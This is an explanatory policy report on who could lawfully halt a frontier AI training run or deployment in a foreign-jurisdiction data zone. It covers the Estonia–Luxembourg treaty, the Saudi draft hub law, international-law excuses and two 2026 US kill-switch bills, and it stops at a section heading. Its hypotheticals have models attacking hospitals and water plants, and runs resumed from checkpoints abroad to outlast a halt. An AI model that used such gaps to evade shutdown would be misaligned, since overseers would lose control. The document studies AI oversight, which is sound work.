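# Who can halt an AI training run or deployment in a data zone under foreign jurisdiction

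## What a foreign-jurisdiction data zone is and what halting AI there involves

A foreign-jurisdiction data zone is a data centre, or a marked-off part of one, that is in one country while another country's law governs what it hosts. When the tenant is a government, the zone is usually called a "data embassy". Estonia set up the first one in Luxembourg, and Monaco later set up its own. Both were created to keep copies of state records safe. In 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would open a similar arrangement to private companies, including AI developers.

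An AI emergency, as the term is used here, is a situation in which a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) training or running in the zone is causing grave harm, or is about to, and ordinary procedure is too slow. Three parties might be able to order a halt lawfully or bring one about in practice: the state whose law applies, the state that controls the land, the power supply and the police, and the company that runs the machines. No government is reported to have ever ordered such a halt, so any account of who could do so has to rest on treaties, statutes, contracts and stops in other settings.

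### How foreign law comes to apply

A state's law ordinarily covers everything on its territory, including foreign companies' servers. Backups in cloud storage rented across several countries are therefore subject to the courts, laws and warrants of whichever state they sit in, as Daniel Nieto, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, explained to Allan (2026) in *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion*. A data embassy, by contrast, rests on a treaty in which the host state grants the servers immunity.

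Estonia had reasons to want a data zone abroad. In 2007 cyberattacks took down 58 Estonian websites at once, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. Euronews (2019) reported that after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Estonians began to debate how the state's data would survive a military attack. The treaty that Estonia and Luxembourg signed on 20 June 2017 makes Estonia's server room in Luxembourg inviolable, which means Luxembourg's officials may not enter, search or seize it without Estonia's consent. The treaty presumes that consent in some emergencies.

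The server room remains Luxembourg territory, and Estonia's rights there extend as far as Luxembourg has agreed. Luxembourg's own publications are inconsistent on this point. The government's website calls the data centres "sovereign territory" of the country that owns the data. But the foreign ministry told parliament, in the memorandum it sent with the treaty, that the data centre is not legally an embassy and that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the 1961 treaty that protects embassies, does not apply. The memorandum is printed in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du Agreement between the Grand Duchy* (2017). It is the better guide, since the two states agreed that international and EU law, supplemented by Luxembourg's own, would govern their treaty. Mando Rachovitsa, a scholar at the University of Nottingham whose abstract appears in Legal Theory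 Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026), describes a *sui generis* (unique) regime that assigns diplomatic status to the data centre. That is consistent with the memorandum if "status" means protections modelled on embassy law. Even an ordinary embassy stands on the host's territory.

### Guest state, host state and operator

The guest state is the state whose law applies inside the zone, the host state is the one whose territory the zone is on, and the operator is whoever runs the machines. In Luxembourg, governments fill most of the operator's role. The Luxembourg state controls the building through its majority stake in the company LuxConnect, and the guest government owns the servers in its room. The treaty text in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation de l’Accord entre le Grand-Duché de Luxembourg* (2022) sets out this arrangement for Monaco.

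In a commercial AI zone, several firms could share the role. One may own the building and its cooling plant, a cloud provider may rent out the chips inside, and a model developer may hold the credentials that start and stop the work. An order can be valid but have no effect if it is addressed to the wrong firm.

The Saudi draft law provides for data "hubs" for both governments and companies. *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), a summary by the law firm Clyde & Co, describes three types. A Private Hub serves a foreign government alone. In an Extended Hub, a private operator hosts its own systems or those of its subscribers under the guest country's law. In a Virtual Hub, a Saudi-based provider serves customers under the law of the approved foreign state they come from. An American AI developer that wanted to run its own machines under American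 law would use an Extended Hub. According to another law firm, Reed Smith, this type requires two agreements with the Saudi authority, one signed by the operator and the other by the guest country.

### Making rules and enforcing them on the spot

A zone treaty can settle whose rules apply without settling who may enforce them on site. International lawyers distinguish a state's right to make rules (jurisdiction to prescribe) from its right to carry out its orders physically (enforcement jurisdiction). A state's rules can apply abroad, so the United States can forbid an American company to do something in Riyadh and fine it in an American court if it disobeys. But a state may not physically enforce its orders in another state's territory without that state's consent. American marshals who entered a Saudi data centre without Saudi consent to switch it off would be breaking international law,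 even with a valid American order.

Inviolability does not close that gap, because it keeps the host's officers out without giving the guest's officers any power to compel people inside. A treaty can go somewhat further. Monaco's agreement with Luxembourg admits representatives of Monaco's judicial authorities to the server rooms. In Saudi Virtual Hubs, foreign courts could issue binding orders about customers' data and Saudi authorities would help enforce them, according to CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025), a third law firm's reading of the draft. But those orders concern data, and a foreign order to stop a computation within the hour would be a much harder test of the same cooperation.

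In *Data embassies*, published in Internet Policy Review, Nighat Nighat calls the model "a bet that legal jurisdiction can substitute for physical control". The bet looks reasonable for guarding records, because the host mostly just has to protect the servers and leave them alone. It looks weaker for halting AI, because somebody has to act on the machines.

### Which zones exist and which are plans

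Only a few nations have formal data embassies today. Gartner expects at least 15% of nations in volatile regions to have agreements for them by 2029, according to *Boom in data embassies predicted as nations combat 'digital bullseye' risk* (Davison, 2026). The newest plan is from Russia and India, which are studying a project to protect and exchange sensitive information between state bodies, according to the Russian news site Infox.ru (*Россия и Индия могут реализовать проект «посольства данных»*, 2026).

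Saudi Arabia's communications regulator, CST (2025), consulted on the draft Global AI Hub Law from 14 April to 14 May 2025. The kingdom had not enacted it by May 2026, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026), published in July, omits it from a list of the year's new Saudi policies on AI and data, which is weak evidence that it had still not been enacted. No enactment had come to light by early December 2026.

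The draft's title is also misleading because, as CMS points out, the draft is a regime for hosting data and does not regulate AI systems or models. Even if it were in force, it would mainly settle whose law governs a zone, and a rule on when an AI system must stop would have to come from elsewhere.

| Host | Guest | Legal basis | Status in December 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | Estonia | Treaty of June 2017 | Running since 2018 | Luxembourg government |
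| Luxembourg | Monaco | Treaty of July 2021 | Running | Luxembourg government |
| Bahrain | Open to foreign tenants | Law of 2018 | Law passed | Internet Policy Review |
| Saudi Arabia | Open to foreign tenants | Draft law of April 2025 | No known enactment | CMS |
| United Arab Emirates | India | None yet | Under exploration | Internet Policy Review |
| India (GIFT City, a financial centre in Gujarat) | Singapore | None yet | Under exploration | Internet Policy Review |
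| Russia and India (roles not announced) | | None yet | Under study | Infox.ru |

Both operating data embassies hold government records. Estonia's backs up data on taxes, land, businesses, identity documents, pensions, legislation and the census. Euronews described it as "nothing more than a room full of servers", but it is also an extension of the government's cloud and could keep services running if the servers at home failed. Monaco keeps a digital twin of its state cloud at Bissen, in central Luxembourg. Nobody has reported frontier AI training in either embassy.

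The large AI campuses in the Gulf, by contrast, have the chips but no enclave status. Amazon's cloud division and the Saudi state-owned company HUMAIN plan to offer up to 50 megawatts (MW) of capacity by 2028 in what they call the kingdom's first "AI Zone", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). "AI Zone" is the name of a commercial collaboration, and no site in Saudi Arabia can claim hub status while the Hub Law is still a draft. The joint UAE–US campus in Abu Dhabi is not a legal enclave either, and American influence there comes from licences and contracts.

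### Training runs, checkpoints and deployment

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. In a training run, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months to adjust those numbers. The chips depend on one another's results, so a fault in one part can stall the whole run. Because faults are common, developers regularly save a copy, called a checkpoint, and resume from the latest one. Stopping a run is therefore routine for the people who control it, though they lose the work done since the last checkpoint and leave expensive chips idle. Stopping does not delete the model, and anyone who has a checkpoint and enough chips can continue the training in another building or country.

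Deployment means running a finished model, for outside users or within the developer's own company. Many copies of the model run separately, each answering its own requests on a modest number of chips. If one site shuts down, the developer's software may send the requests to another. A complete stop requires reaching every site that has the weights, and there may be no full list of those sites if somebody has stolen or published the weights. Halting a deployment cuts off whoever is relying on the model that day, which could include a hospital, whereas halting a training run mostly hurts the developer.

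An order to stop "the AI" in a zone is therefore ambiguous, because it could cover training, deployment or both, and stopping one does not stop the other. It may not be obvious which of the two is dangerous, because developers now train models partly by letting them act in computer environments, and a model could do damage during training. Deleting every copy of the weights is a separate step that, unlike a halt, rules out a restart.

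### The five steps of a halt

Whatever it covers, a halt takes five steps, and a different party may hold each one.

1. Somebody decides that the danger justifies a stop. The developer will often see the warning signs first, because it has the logs. A government may know only what the developer tells it.
2. Somebody gives the order. Inside a company a manager's instruction is enough. A state's halt order, meaning a binding instruction to stop training, deployment or both, needs a legal power behind it and an addressee with a duty to obey.
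3. Somebody carries it out, by ending the jobs in software, withdrawing access, shutting down the servers or cutting the electricity. An engineer can do the first two from another continent. Cutting the supply takes control of the grid connection or of the switchgear on site.
4. Somebody verifies that the system has stopped. A steep fall in a site's electricity use is good evidence that its chips are idle, but it tells an inspector nothing about copies elsewhere.
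5. Somebody decides whether the system may run again, and on what evidence. This power is restart authority. If nobody has assigned it beforehand, whoever has the machines will in effect exercise it.

Halting AI in a data zone takes more than the third step, physically shutting the system down. A host state that does this without the legal power to do so may face a claim from the guest state. The guest state may have a strong emergency statute but no one on site to carry out the shutdown.

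### A hypothetical 500 MW zone

The following example is a hypothetical 500 MW data zone in Saudi Arabia. The United States is the guest state, and the operator is an American AI developer with an Extended Hub. Part of the zone trains the developer's next model, and the rest serves its current one to users. The developer also has a second training site outside Saudi Arabia, with copies of the checkpoints. For this zone to exist, Saudi Arabia would have to enact its draft law largely as written, the United States would have to sign a bilateral agreement, and the developer would have to reach its own agreement with the Saudi authority. None of this is known to have happened.

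The hypothetical zone's size is realistic. Computer Weekly reported that Nvidia's deal with Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund starts with 18,000 chips, the first stage of a plan for "several hundred thousand" within five years, consuming 500 MW. The kingdom's ambitions have since grown to more than 14 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026), and the hypothetical zone would take up less than 4% of that.

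There is also some basis for the choice of guest state. EnterpriseAM, summarising a Bloomberg report, wrote that the draft law could give the United States control over computing power in Saudi data embassies, as a way to keep China from acquiring advanced military AI through Saudi firms. That concern was about who gets to use the chips, and an agreement written to address it might not mention stopping a model that an American company is already running on them.

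If Saudi Arabia cut the power to the zone, training there would stop, but the developer could resume the run at its second training site from the last checkpoint. An American order to the developer could cover both sites because it would bind the company wherever its machines are, but it would work only if the company obeyed.

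## What zone agreements and host law let the host state do

Whether Saudi Arabia could lawfully cut the power to the hypothetical 500 MW zone would depend mostly on what it had promised the United States. The two countries have no agreement on such a zone, so the best guide to what one might contain is the treaty behind Estonia's server room in Luxembourg, a five-page text written for backups of state records. The treaty deals quite differently with the three ways a host can stop a machine on its soil: sending officers in, cutting the electricity or the network from outside, and ordering the machine's operator to shut it down.

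### The Estonia–Luxembourg agreement

Article 3 of the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* (2017) makes the premises inviolable, even to police and soldiers. Luxembourg may presume Estonia's approval to enter only for "fire or other emergencies" that need immediate protective measures and could endanger safety.

A dangerous AI model might fit those words. The treaty doesn't list the "other emergencies", and nothing in the clause requires the danger to be physical or to fall on people in Luxembourg. But lawyers usually read a general phrase in light of the specific example next to it, which here is fire. A fire threatens the building and its neighbours, so officers who enter to put it out are partly helping the tenant. A model attacking a hospital network on another continent threatens neither, and officers who enter to stop it may be acting against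 the tenant's wishes. A tribunal could rule either way. Luxembourg would have a much stronger case if the model were disabling Luxembourg's ambulance dispatch than if a training run had only produced alarming test results.

Presumed approval also works best when nobody can reach the guest state. If a fire breaks out at night, Luxembourg does not have to wait for Estonia to answer. In an AI emergency, the guest state may already be in contact and refusing, and the treaty has no rule on whether an express refusal defeats the presumption.

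A right to enter is also less than a right to switch equipment off. Article 5 gives Estonia's equipment immunity from "every form of legal process", and Article 6 treats its stored data as inviolable archives. Luxembourg could reply that the emergency exception would be pointless if officers could enter but not take the protective measure the emergency required, even if that meant unplugging a machine. That argument seems right for a burning server rack and at least arguable for a model. It would not cover reading the logs or copying the weights, so officers might be able to shut a system down without being able to find out what it had been doing.

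Luxembourg could cut off power or communications without entering the premises, but doing so would breach other clauses. It must provide the premises "in full working condition" and protect them as well as it protects its own facilities. The treaty does not mention electricity, but a data centre without power is not in working condition. Article 6 forbids restrictions "of any kind" on communications, with no exception for emergencies, so an officer who enters the server room during an emergency has a better legal footing than a technician who disconnects a fibre cable in the street.

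Luxembourg could not justify cutting power to the premises as *force majeure*. The treaty defines the term as an unforeseeable event beyond the parties' control that prevents them from meeting their obligations, and a government's own decision to open a circuit breaker is not such an event. The term also appears in only one operative clause, which gives the premises the same priority as diplomatic missions when communications fail.

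No clause in the agreement gives Luxembourg the power to order a stop. Article 7 comes closest, prohibiting any use of the premises that is incompatible with the agreement's purpose or with international law. That purpose is hosting Estonian data and information systems, so Luxembourg could reasonably object if Estonia rented the room to a company training a frontier model. But the premises would remain inviolable even if Estonia breached Article 7, and the two states would have to settle the dispute by negotiation and then, if that failed, before three arbitrators. Each state has two months to appoint one arbitrator, and either state can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make any missing appointments only after three months.

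Termination is even slower. Estonia or Luxembourg can end the agreement without giving a reason, but only with 24 months' notice, and a training run that lasts weeks or months would finish long before then. Even after the agreement ends, Luxembourg may hand over the equipment and archives only to Estonia's representative.

### Why embassy law does not fill the gaps

Embassy law would let a host state do even less. Under Article 22 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961), the host's agents may not enter an embassy without the consent of the head of mission, even in a fire. The drafters considered an exception for emergencies and left it out. Article 41 requires diplomats to respect local law and to use the premises only for the mission's functions, but the host may not enter even if they break these rules. The International Court of Justice held in 1980, in the case about the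 American hostages in Tehran, that the host's remedy is to expel the diplomats or break off relations. Even then, Article 45 requires the host to respect and protect the premises, property and archives.

Consulates get weaker protection. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations (1963) lets the host assume consent to entry "in case of fire or other disaster requiring prompt protective action". The Luxembourg clause clearly resembles this one but uses "emergencies" instead of "disaster". The broader word supports the argument that a software failure can qualify, although neither state is known to have chosen it for that reason.

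Neither convention automatically covers a data centre. They protect buildings that a state uses for the work of an embassy or consulate, such as representing its government and helping its citizens. Running servers at a separate site is not that kind of work, and training a commercial model is even further from it. Estonia and Luxembourg acknowledged this in the preamble to their agreement, where they described the agreement as being "in the spirit of" the 1961 convention but called the convention "not sufficient" for hosting data.

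A zone therefore has only the protection its host has granted, and otherwise the host's ordinary law applies. For example, India, which may host a data embassy for Singapore, has no separate policy that would give data embassies diplomatic immunity, according to IMPRI's *The future of Statehood in Cyberspace* (2026). A host can also grant protection to tenants that are not states. *Inviolability in the digital era* (Raab-Gray and Marelli, 2025) discusses an agreement on privileges and immunities between Luxembourg and the International Committee of the Red Cross. However, that agreement is a poor precedent for an AI company because the Red Cross has a humanitarian mandate under treaties.

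Guest states will push for as much immunity as they can get. In Bloomberg Law's *Baker Botts partners examine benefits, risks of data embassies*, partners at the law firm expect data embassy treaties to aim for the highest immunity compatible with running a data centre, and expect the host to want a clause against improper use. If negotiators follow that pattern, the host will have the right to complain about a dangerous model but not to stop it.

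Rachovitsa takes a more favourable view of the Estonian arrangement, arguing in the abstract on Legal Theory Blog that a state can exercise digital sovereignty effectively outside its territory by combining a carefully written treaty with the right technology. The paper uses diplomatic law and EU cybersecurity law to examine the two states' duties on the functioning, inviolability and protection of the centre. It also covers what third states owe the centre under diplomatic law, the law of armed conflict and the principle of sovereignty. Those duties are relevant to a halt because a third state might try to stop a dangerous model by hacking it. However, the paper is about a government's own records and services, and the better a treaty protects those from interruption, the harder it is to stop a model against the guest's wishes.

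### What the Saudi draft would allow

Saudi officials now market the Global AI Hub Law as if investors could already use it. The August edition of *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (2026), an investor brochure from the Saudi communications ministry (MCIT), refers to "the new Global AI Hub Law" and offers all three types of hub. According to Reed Smith, the law would take effect sixty days after publication in the kingdom's Official Gazette, but no enactment is known. The brochure is therefore stronger evidence of what Saudi Arabia wants to offer investors than of the current law.

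For Private Hubs, which serve a foreign government alone, the draft envisages "appropriate immunities and privileges" for the staff, premises, communications, data and technology, according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law*. A bilateral agreement would fix their extent. The draft also has an emergency exception, but the published accounts of it differ in ways that would matter a great deal to somebody trying to stop a model:

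- O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, gives the narrowest version, in which Saudi authorities may enter only to deal with critical threats such as fire or a national emergency.
- Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) has local authorities being able to "intervene during emergencies", which could cover more than entry.
- Singh (2025), in *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law*, adds floods and cybersecurity threats to the list and describes a power to intervene directly in a hub's operations.

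On Singh's version, a model breaking into Saudi computer networks would be close to a textbook case. But only Singh mentions cyber threats, and the other two accounts come from lawyers. "National emergency" may be more useful to the host, because a government normally decides for itself when it has one. Applying the phrase to a model whose victims were all abroad would still be a stretch.

Saudi Arabia would take on supply duties much like Luxembourg's. O'Connell expects the kingdom to pledge in each bilateral agreement to safeguard the hub's connectivity and resources. In return, the guest state would have to follow international law and avoid compromising Saudi infrastructure, according to Al Tamimi & Company. If a model in the hub attacked the Saudi grid, the guest state would breach that condition, and Saudi Arabia would have a strong argument for cutting the power, though no clause expressly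 allows it to.

A footnote on Private Hubs in the ministry's brochure goes further than any of the law firms do. It says that law enforcement jurisdiction "follows the originating (guest) country". Read literally, this means Saudi police would have no role inside these hubs and American marshals might have one, which would close the gap between making rules and enforcing them on site. But one line in a sales document is weak support for so large a concession, and the footnote is subject to the bilateral agreements.

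The terms are least clear for Extended Hubs, the type in the 500 MW example. According to Al Tamimi & Company, the rules for Private Hubs also apply to Extended Hubs unless the parties agree otherwise. The emergency exception and the supply duties would then both apply, and perhaps the immunities too. CMS found the draft's wording on the immunities less than "crystal clear", and Singh describes the privileges as limited, but MCIT promises private operators "full sovereignty and diplomatic immunity" through agreements between governments. These accounts conflict, and the bilateral agreement would have to settle which protections apply.

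Saudi Arabia would have one extra way to press for a halt in an Extended Hub. Outside the hub, operators remain subject to Saudi law unless the kingdom exempts them, so the authorities could send a halt order to the developer's office in Riyadh and penalise the company if it refused. Whether that stopped anything would depend on where the engineers with the credentials were. If they were all in California, the Riyadh staff could only pass the order on. The kingdom could also ask for a duty to stop in its separate agreement with the operator, without having to negotiate it with Washington in a treaty. American negotiators would presumably try to limit that duty.

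Saudi Arabia would keep the most power over Virtual Hubs. A Saudi-based provider runs these hubs, and CMS lists no immunities for them. Courts and authorities of the customer's home state would have exclusive jurisdiction over "customer content", which covers software and data and so presumably includes a model's weights. But the draft, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, would let the kingdom "take action" where it reasonably considered that hosting or processing the content could constitute "a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state".

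That clause suits an AI emergency better than anything in the Luxembourg treaty. Training and running a model are both forms of processing. The word "could" sets a low threshold, since the authorities would not have to wait for the harm to occur. Harm to another country is enough, so Saudi Arabia could act against a model that was attacking Jordan or Japan. The clause's main weakness is that any action has to be "under" Saudi or international law. It preserves powers that exist elsewhere and does not obviously create a new one, so an official seeking a shutdown would still have to find a Saudi statute that authorised it. Clyde & Co note that a Virtual Hub does not necessarily need a bilateral agreement. Without one, the customer's home state would have no hub treaty to invoke against Saudi Arabia.

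### Ending the arrangement and stopping a run

The Saudi Council of Ministers, or its delegate, could terminate any hub agreement or cancel an approval to protect the kingdom's safety, national security and sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations with the guest country ended. The decision itself might take an afternoon, so the power looks usable in an emergency.

Termination is slow to take effect because the law's protections outlast the agreement, though published accounts differ on how long. Pinsent Masons report that the law's provisions would continue for 120 days after any termination, or longer if the notice specified it. Al Tamimi & Company, summarising Article 9, say that Private and Extended Hubs get the period set in their own bilateral agreement and that the 120 days applies only to Virtual Hubs. Reed Smith also describes a split by hub type, with either an agreed period or up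 to 120 days. The split is the likelier meaning, because two of the three accounts support it and the more detailed of those cites a specific article. On that reading, the United States could negotiate a much longer period for its zone, and the 24 months in the Luxembourg treaty would be an obvious precedent.

On either reading, termination would not stop a run immediately. The extra time is meant to let the tenant move its data and services to another host, so the developer could keep training while it transferred its checkpoints abroad. Termination withdraws the zone's legal status, and nothing in the published accounts indicates that it also requires the operator to stop computing. If the concern is that a model might become uncontrollable, giving its owner four months to relocate it could make things worse.

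Saudi Arabia's last resort under the draft is a general clause providing that nothing in the law may prejudice the kingdom's safety, national security, diplomatic relations or sovereignty. A Saudi official would probably read it as permission to override a hub's immunities in a crisis, and a Saudi court would be very unlikely to disagree during one. The United States would have a good answer at the international level, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) bars a state from using its own domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. The clause would therefore protect Saudi Arabia against an American claim only if the bilateral agreement contained a similar one.

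### Bahrain's law

Bahrain's Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018 is the only data embassy law any country has passed, according to Internet Policy Review. It covers cloud services for foreign customers and places their content under the law of their home state, whose courts can issue orders about accessing, disclosing and preserving it. In that respect it is most similar to the Saudi Virtual Hub.

The decree deals more with content than with buildings, so Bahrain's police and regulators appear to keep their usual authority over the premises, the electricity and the local provider. Because the decree is a statute and not a treaty, Bahrain could amend it alone, whereas Luxembourg needs Estonia's agreement to change their treaty. A foreign government that wanted a firm promise against a shutdown would need a separate agreement with Bahrain. Nothing in the decree lets the customer's home state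 order a computation to stop, so a halt order from either state would have to rest on other law.

### When international law excuses a breach

A host that cuts the power in breach of its agreement may still have a defence. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, set out the accepted excuses in its Articles on State Responsibility (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as binding custom. Three of the excuses are relevant here.

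Necessity, under Article 25, is the most promising excuse. Saudi Arabia would have to show that cutting the power was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and that the cut did not seriously damage an essential interest of the United States or of the international community. A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the emergency or if the obligation in question rules that excuse out.

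Courts apply these tests strictly. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on dams it had agreed by treaty to build with Czechoslovakia, because it feared they would harm the environment and Budapest's drinking water. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that protecting these was an essential interest, but ruled against Hungary because the dangers were too uncertain in 1989 and Hungary had other ways of dealing with them.

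A plea of necessity for halting an AI training run could easily fail for the same reasons. Suppose Saudi officials learn that the model being trained in the zone has scored badly on a safety test. The developer has the logs and disputes the result, and nobody can say when, if ever, the harm would occur. The peril is possible but probably not imminent. The requirement that halting the run be the "only way" to protect the state's interest is just as demanding. If a phone call to the developer or to Washington would stop the run, Saudi Arabia has to make the call first. Cutting the power may also not protect the interest at all if the run just moves to the second training site in another country.

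Necessity is easier to argue for a deployed model. If the copies of a model that were shutting down Saudi water plants were running on the zone's chips, and the developer had not answered for an hour, necessity would probably cover a power cut. The United States might reply that Saudi Arabia had contributed to the emergency by inviting the zone in and supplying it, but the Commission's commentary requires a substantial contribution, and ordinary hosting does not seem to qualify. It would be harder to answer the argument that the two states had already settled when the host could act by including an emergency clause in the agreement, which left little room for a wider excuse.

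Distress under Article 24 is much narrower. It covers an official who has no other reasonable way to save their own life or the lives of people in their care. The usual examples are a pilot or a ship's captain who enters foreign territory in a storm. It could excuse a fire officer who broke into a server hall to rescue trapped technicians. It would not normally cover a government protecting the public at large. It also does not apply if the act is likely to create a comparable or greater danger, which might be the case if officials cut off a model that a hospital relied on.

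Article 22 excuses countermeasures, which respond to another state's breach. Saudi Arabia could suspend its duty to supply the zone to make the United States comply with its own obligations. The United States must first have breached an obligation, however, and what a private company's model does is not an act of the American state merely because American law governs the building. But under the Saudi draft, according to Pinsent Masons, the guest government would have to guarantee that the operator of an Extended Hub complied with the relevant laws and with international good practice. If the operator ignored a legal duty to control its model, the guest government might then itself be in breach.

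Countermeasures must also be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, which favours a temporary power cut over wiping the machines. The host must normally ask the other state to comply and give notice first, though it may take urgent measures to preserve its rights. Under Article 50, countermeasures must respect the inviolability of diplomatic premises, archives and documents. If a data centre has diplomatic status, as Rachovitsa says Estonia's does, the host may not enter it as a countermeasure. If it is not legally an embassy, which is Luxembourg's position, that rule may not protect the room, although the treaty separately makes the data inviolable. In either case, cutting the electricity outside the data centre would be easier to defend than entering it.

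The host also has a duty to other states not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to their rights. The International Court of Justice stated this duty in 1949, when it held Albania responsible after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The host keeps this duty when it leases out a data zone, because the land is still its territory. If Saudi Arabia knew that a model in the zone was attacking Jordanian hospitals and did nothing, Jordan could have a claim against Saudi Arabia, whatever immunities the Saudis had given the Americans.

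The duty requires reasonable effort. Saudi Arabia would have to warn Jordan and press the United States and the developer to act. If that failed, it could be obliged to Jordan to cut the power and to the United States to keep supplying it. The duty to Jordan does not cancel the treaty with the United States, but it would make a plea of necessity more convincing. In a Virtual Hub the conflict mostly disappears, because the draft expressly lets the kingdom act against harm to "any other state". A host that negotiates a Private or Extended Hub has good reason to ask for the same wording.

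Even a successful excuse is of limited use during the emergency itself. The host state uses it to answer a claim that the guest state brings afterwards. The excuse lasts only as long as the emergency does, and the host may still owe compensation under Article 27 of the Commission's articles. It also gives nobody inside the host state any authority to act, so the engineer at the grid company would still need a lawful instruction under Saudi law before opening the breaker.

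### Host powers by type of zone

The table shows the host's position without accounting for any excuse under general international law. The Saudi rows are based on published accounts of the draft and show the position if it becomes law unchanged.

| Zone | Enter | Cut power or network | Order a stop | End the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg | With Estonia's approval, which Luxembourg may presume in a fire or other emergency | Breaches the duty to keep the premises working and the ban on restricting communications | No power in the treaty | 24 months' notice |
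| Saudi Private Hub | In emergencies; accounts differ on which | Likely to breach the kingdom's pledge of connectivity and resources | No clear power | Council of Ministers; protections probably last for the period in the bilateral agreement |
| Saudi Extended Hub | As for a Private Hub, unless the parties agree otherwise | As for a Private Hub, unless the parties agree otherwise | No clear power inside the hub; Saudi law reaches the operator outside it | As for a Private Hub |
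| Saudi Virtual Hub | Under ordinary Saudi law; no listed immunity | No known pledge against it | May "take action" against harmful hosting or processing, if another law supplies the power | Council of Ministers; protections last 120 days |
| Bahrain, under the 2018 law | Ordinary Bahraini law appears to apply | No known pledge against it | Depends on other Bahraini law | Bahrain can amend the law alone |

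## Which emergency laws and bills allow a halt order, and how far they reach

Any state that orders a halt to a model needs a law authorizing the order. The United States, the guest state in the 500 MW example, had no statute written for that purpose in early December 2026, although two bills before Congress would create one. The European Union can already force a model off its market, and British parliamentarians have proposed an emergency power over AI in the UK.

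### What the US government can use now

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in early June 2026, covers frontier AI but creates no power to halt it. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the order does not say who may stop a deployment, and section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The order's firmest instruction, in section 4, is for the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which might lead to punishment after an AI emergency but would not end the emergency. State AI laws do not provide a halt power either, and according to Perez they impose duties to report, assess or disclose. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 requiring developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it.

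Lawyers looking for a halt power have therefore turned to older statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. The Export Control Reform Act (2018) is the most usable. It lets the Commerce Department require a licence before controlled technology goes abroad or reaches foreign nationals, and the department can impose that requirement on a single company by letter. An export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, though the government did not publish it or state its legal basis. The statute governs who may receive a technology and where it may go. It could stop a developer from sending checkpoints from Saudi Arabia to a third country, but is a less natural basis for ordering an American company to stop using its own model.

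The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) lets the President block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. A zone in Saudi Arabia would have a foreign landlord and a foreign electricity supplier, so the property test looks easy to meet. The threat test is harder, because having chips near Riyadh does not obviously make a model a foreign threat if Americans designed it and run it from California. The act also exempts "informational materials", and a developer would surely argue that model weights qualify.

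Two other statutes provide weaker grounds for a halt order. The Defense Production Act (1950), which Congress has to renew periodically, lets the government require companies to fill its orders first. In theory, the government could stop a training run indirectly by claiming the developer's chips for defence work. Section 706 of the Communications Act (1934) lets the President close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one, but only within US jurisdiction, so it would not cover a data zone abroad.

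### The two bills of July 2026

Two bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would give a cabinet member explicit power to halt a frontier model. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is the broader of the two. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran.

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
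|---|---|---|
| Who orders | Commerce Secretary, after consulting a new Under Secretary for AI Security | Homeland Security Secretary, through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Trigger | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident" that has already occurred |
| Training | Yes, as "development" | Not among the listed actions |
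| Deployment | Yes, including use inside the company | Yes, but doubtful for a model the company has not released |
| Duration | Provisional order up to 45 days; final orders up to 90 days, renewable | No limit stated |
| Highest penalty | $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations | $20 million a day |
| Review | Hearing at the Commerce Department; courts only after a final order, except on constitutional claims | Petition to the department within 48 hours; federal appeals court within 60 days |
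| Restart | The order must state the conditions, and the Secretary must lift it once they are met | No procedure |
| Check that the system has stopped | None in section 8 | Audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review |

Neither bill had become law by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending after its referral to two House committees. Trahan published a revised outline of the act on 19 November that would let states keep more protective AI laws, but the matching bill text had not appeared by the end of the month. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was still in the Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, when all unfinished bills lapse, but that looks unlikely.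 *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that senators of both parties expected no AI legislation to move, even as Kennedy prepared a bill requiring developers to build in a shutdown mechanism. Lieu's prospects improve in January, when Democrats take over the House and he joins its leadership, but he would have to reintroduce the bill.

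### The FRONTIER Act: stopping a run before harm occurs

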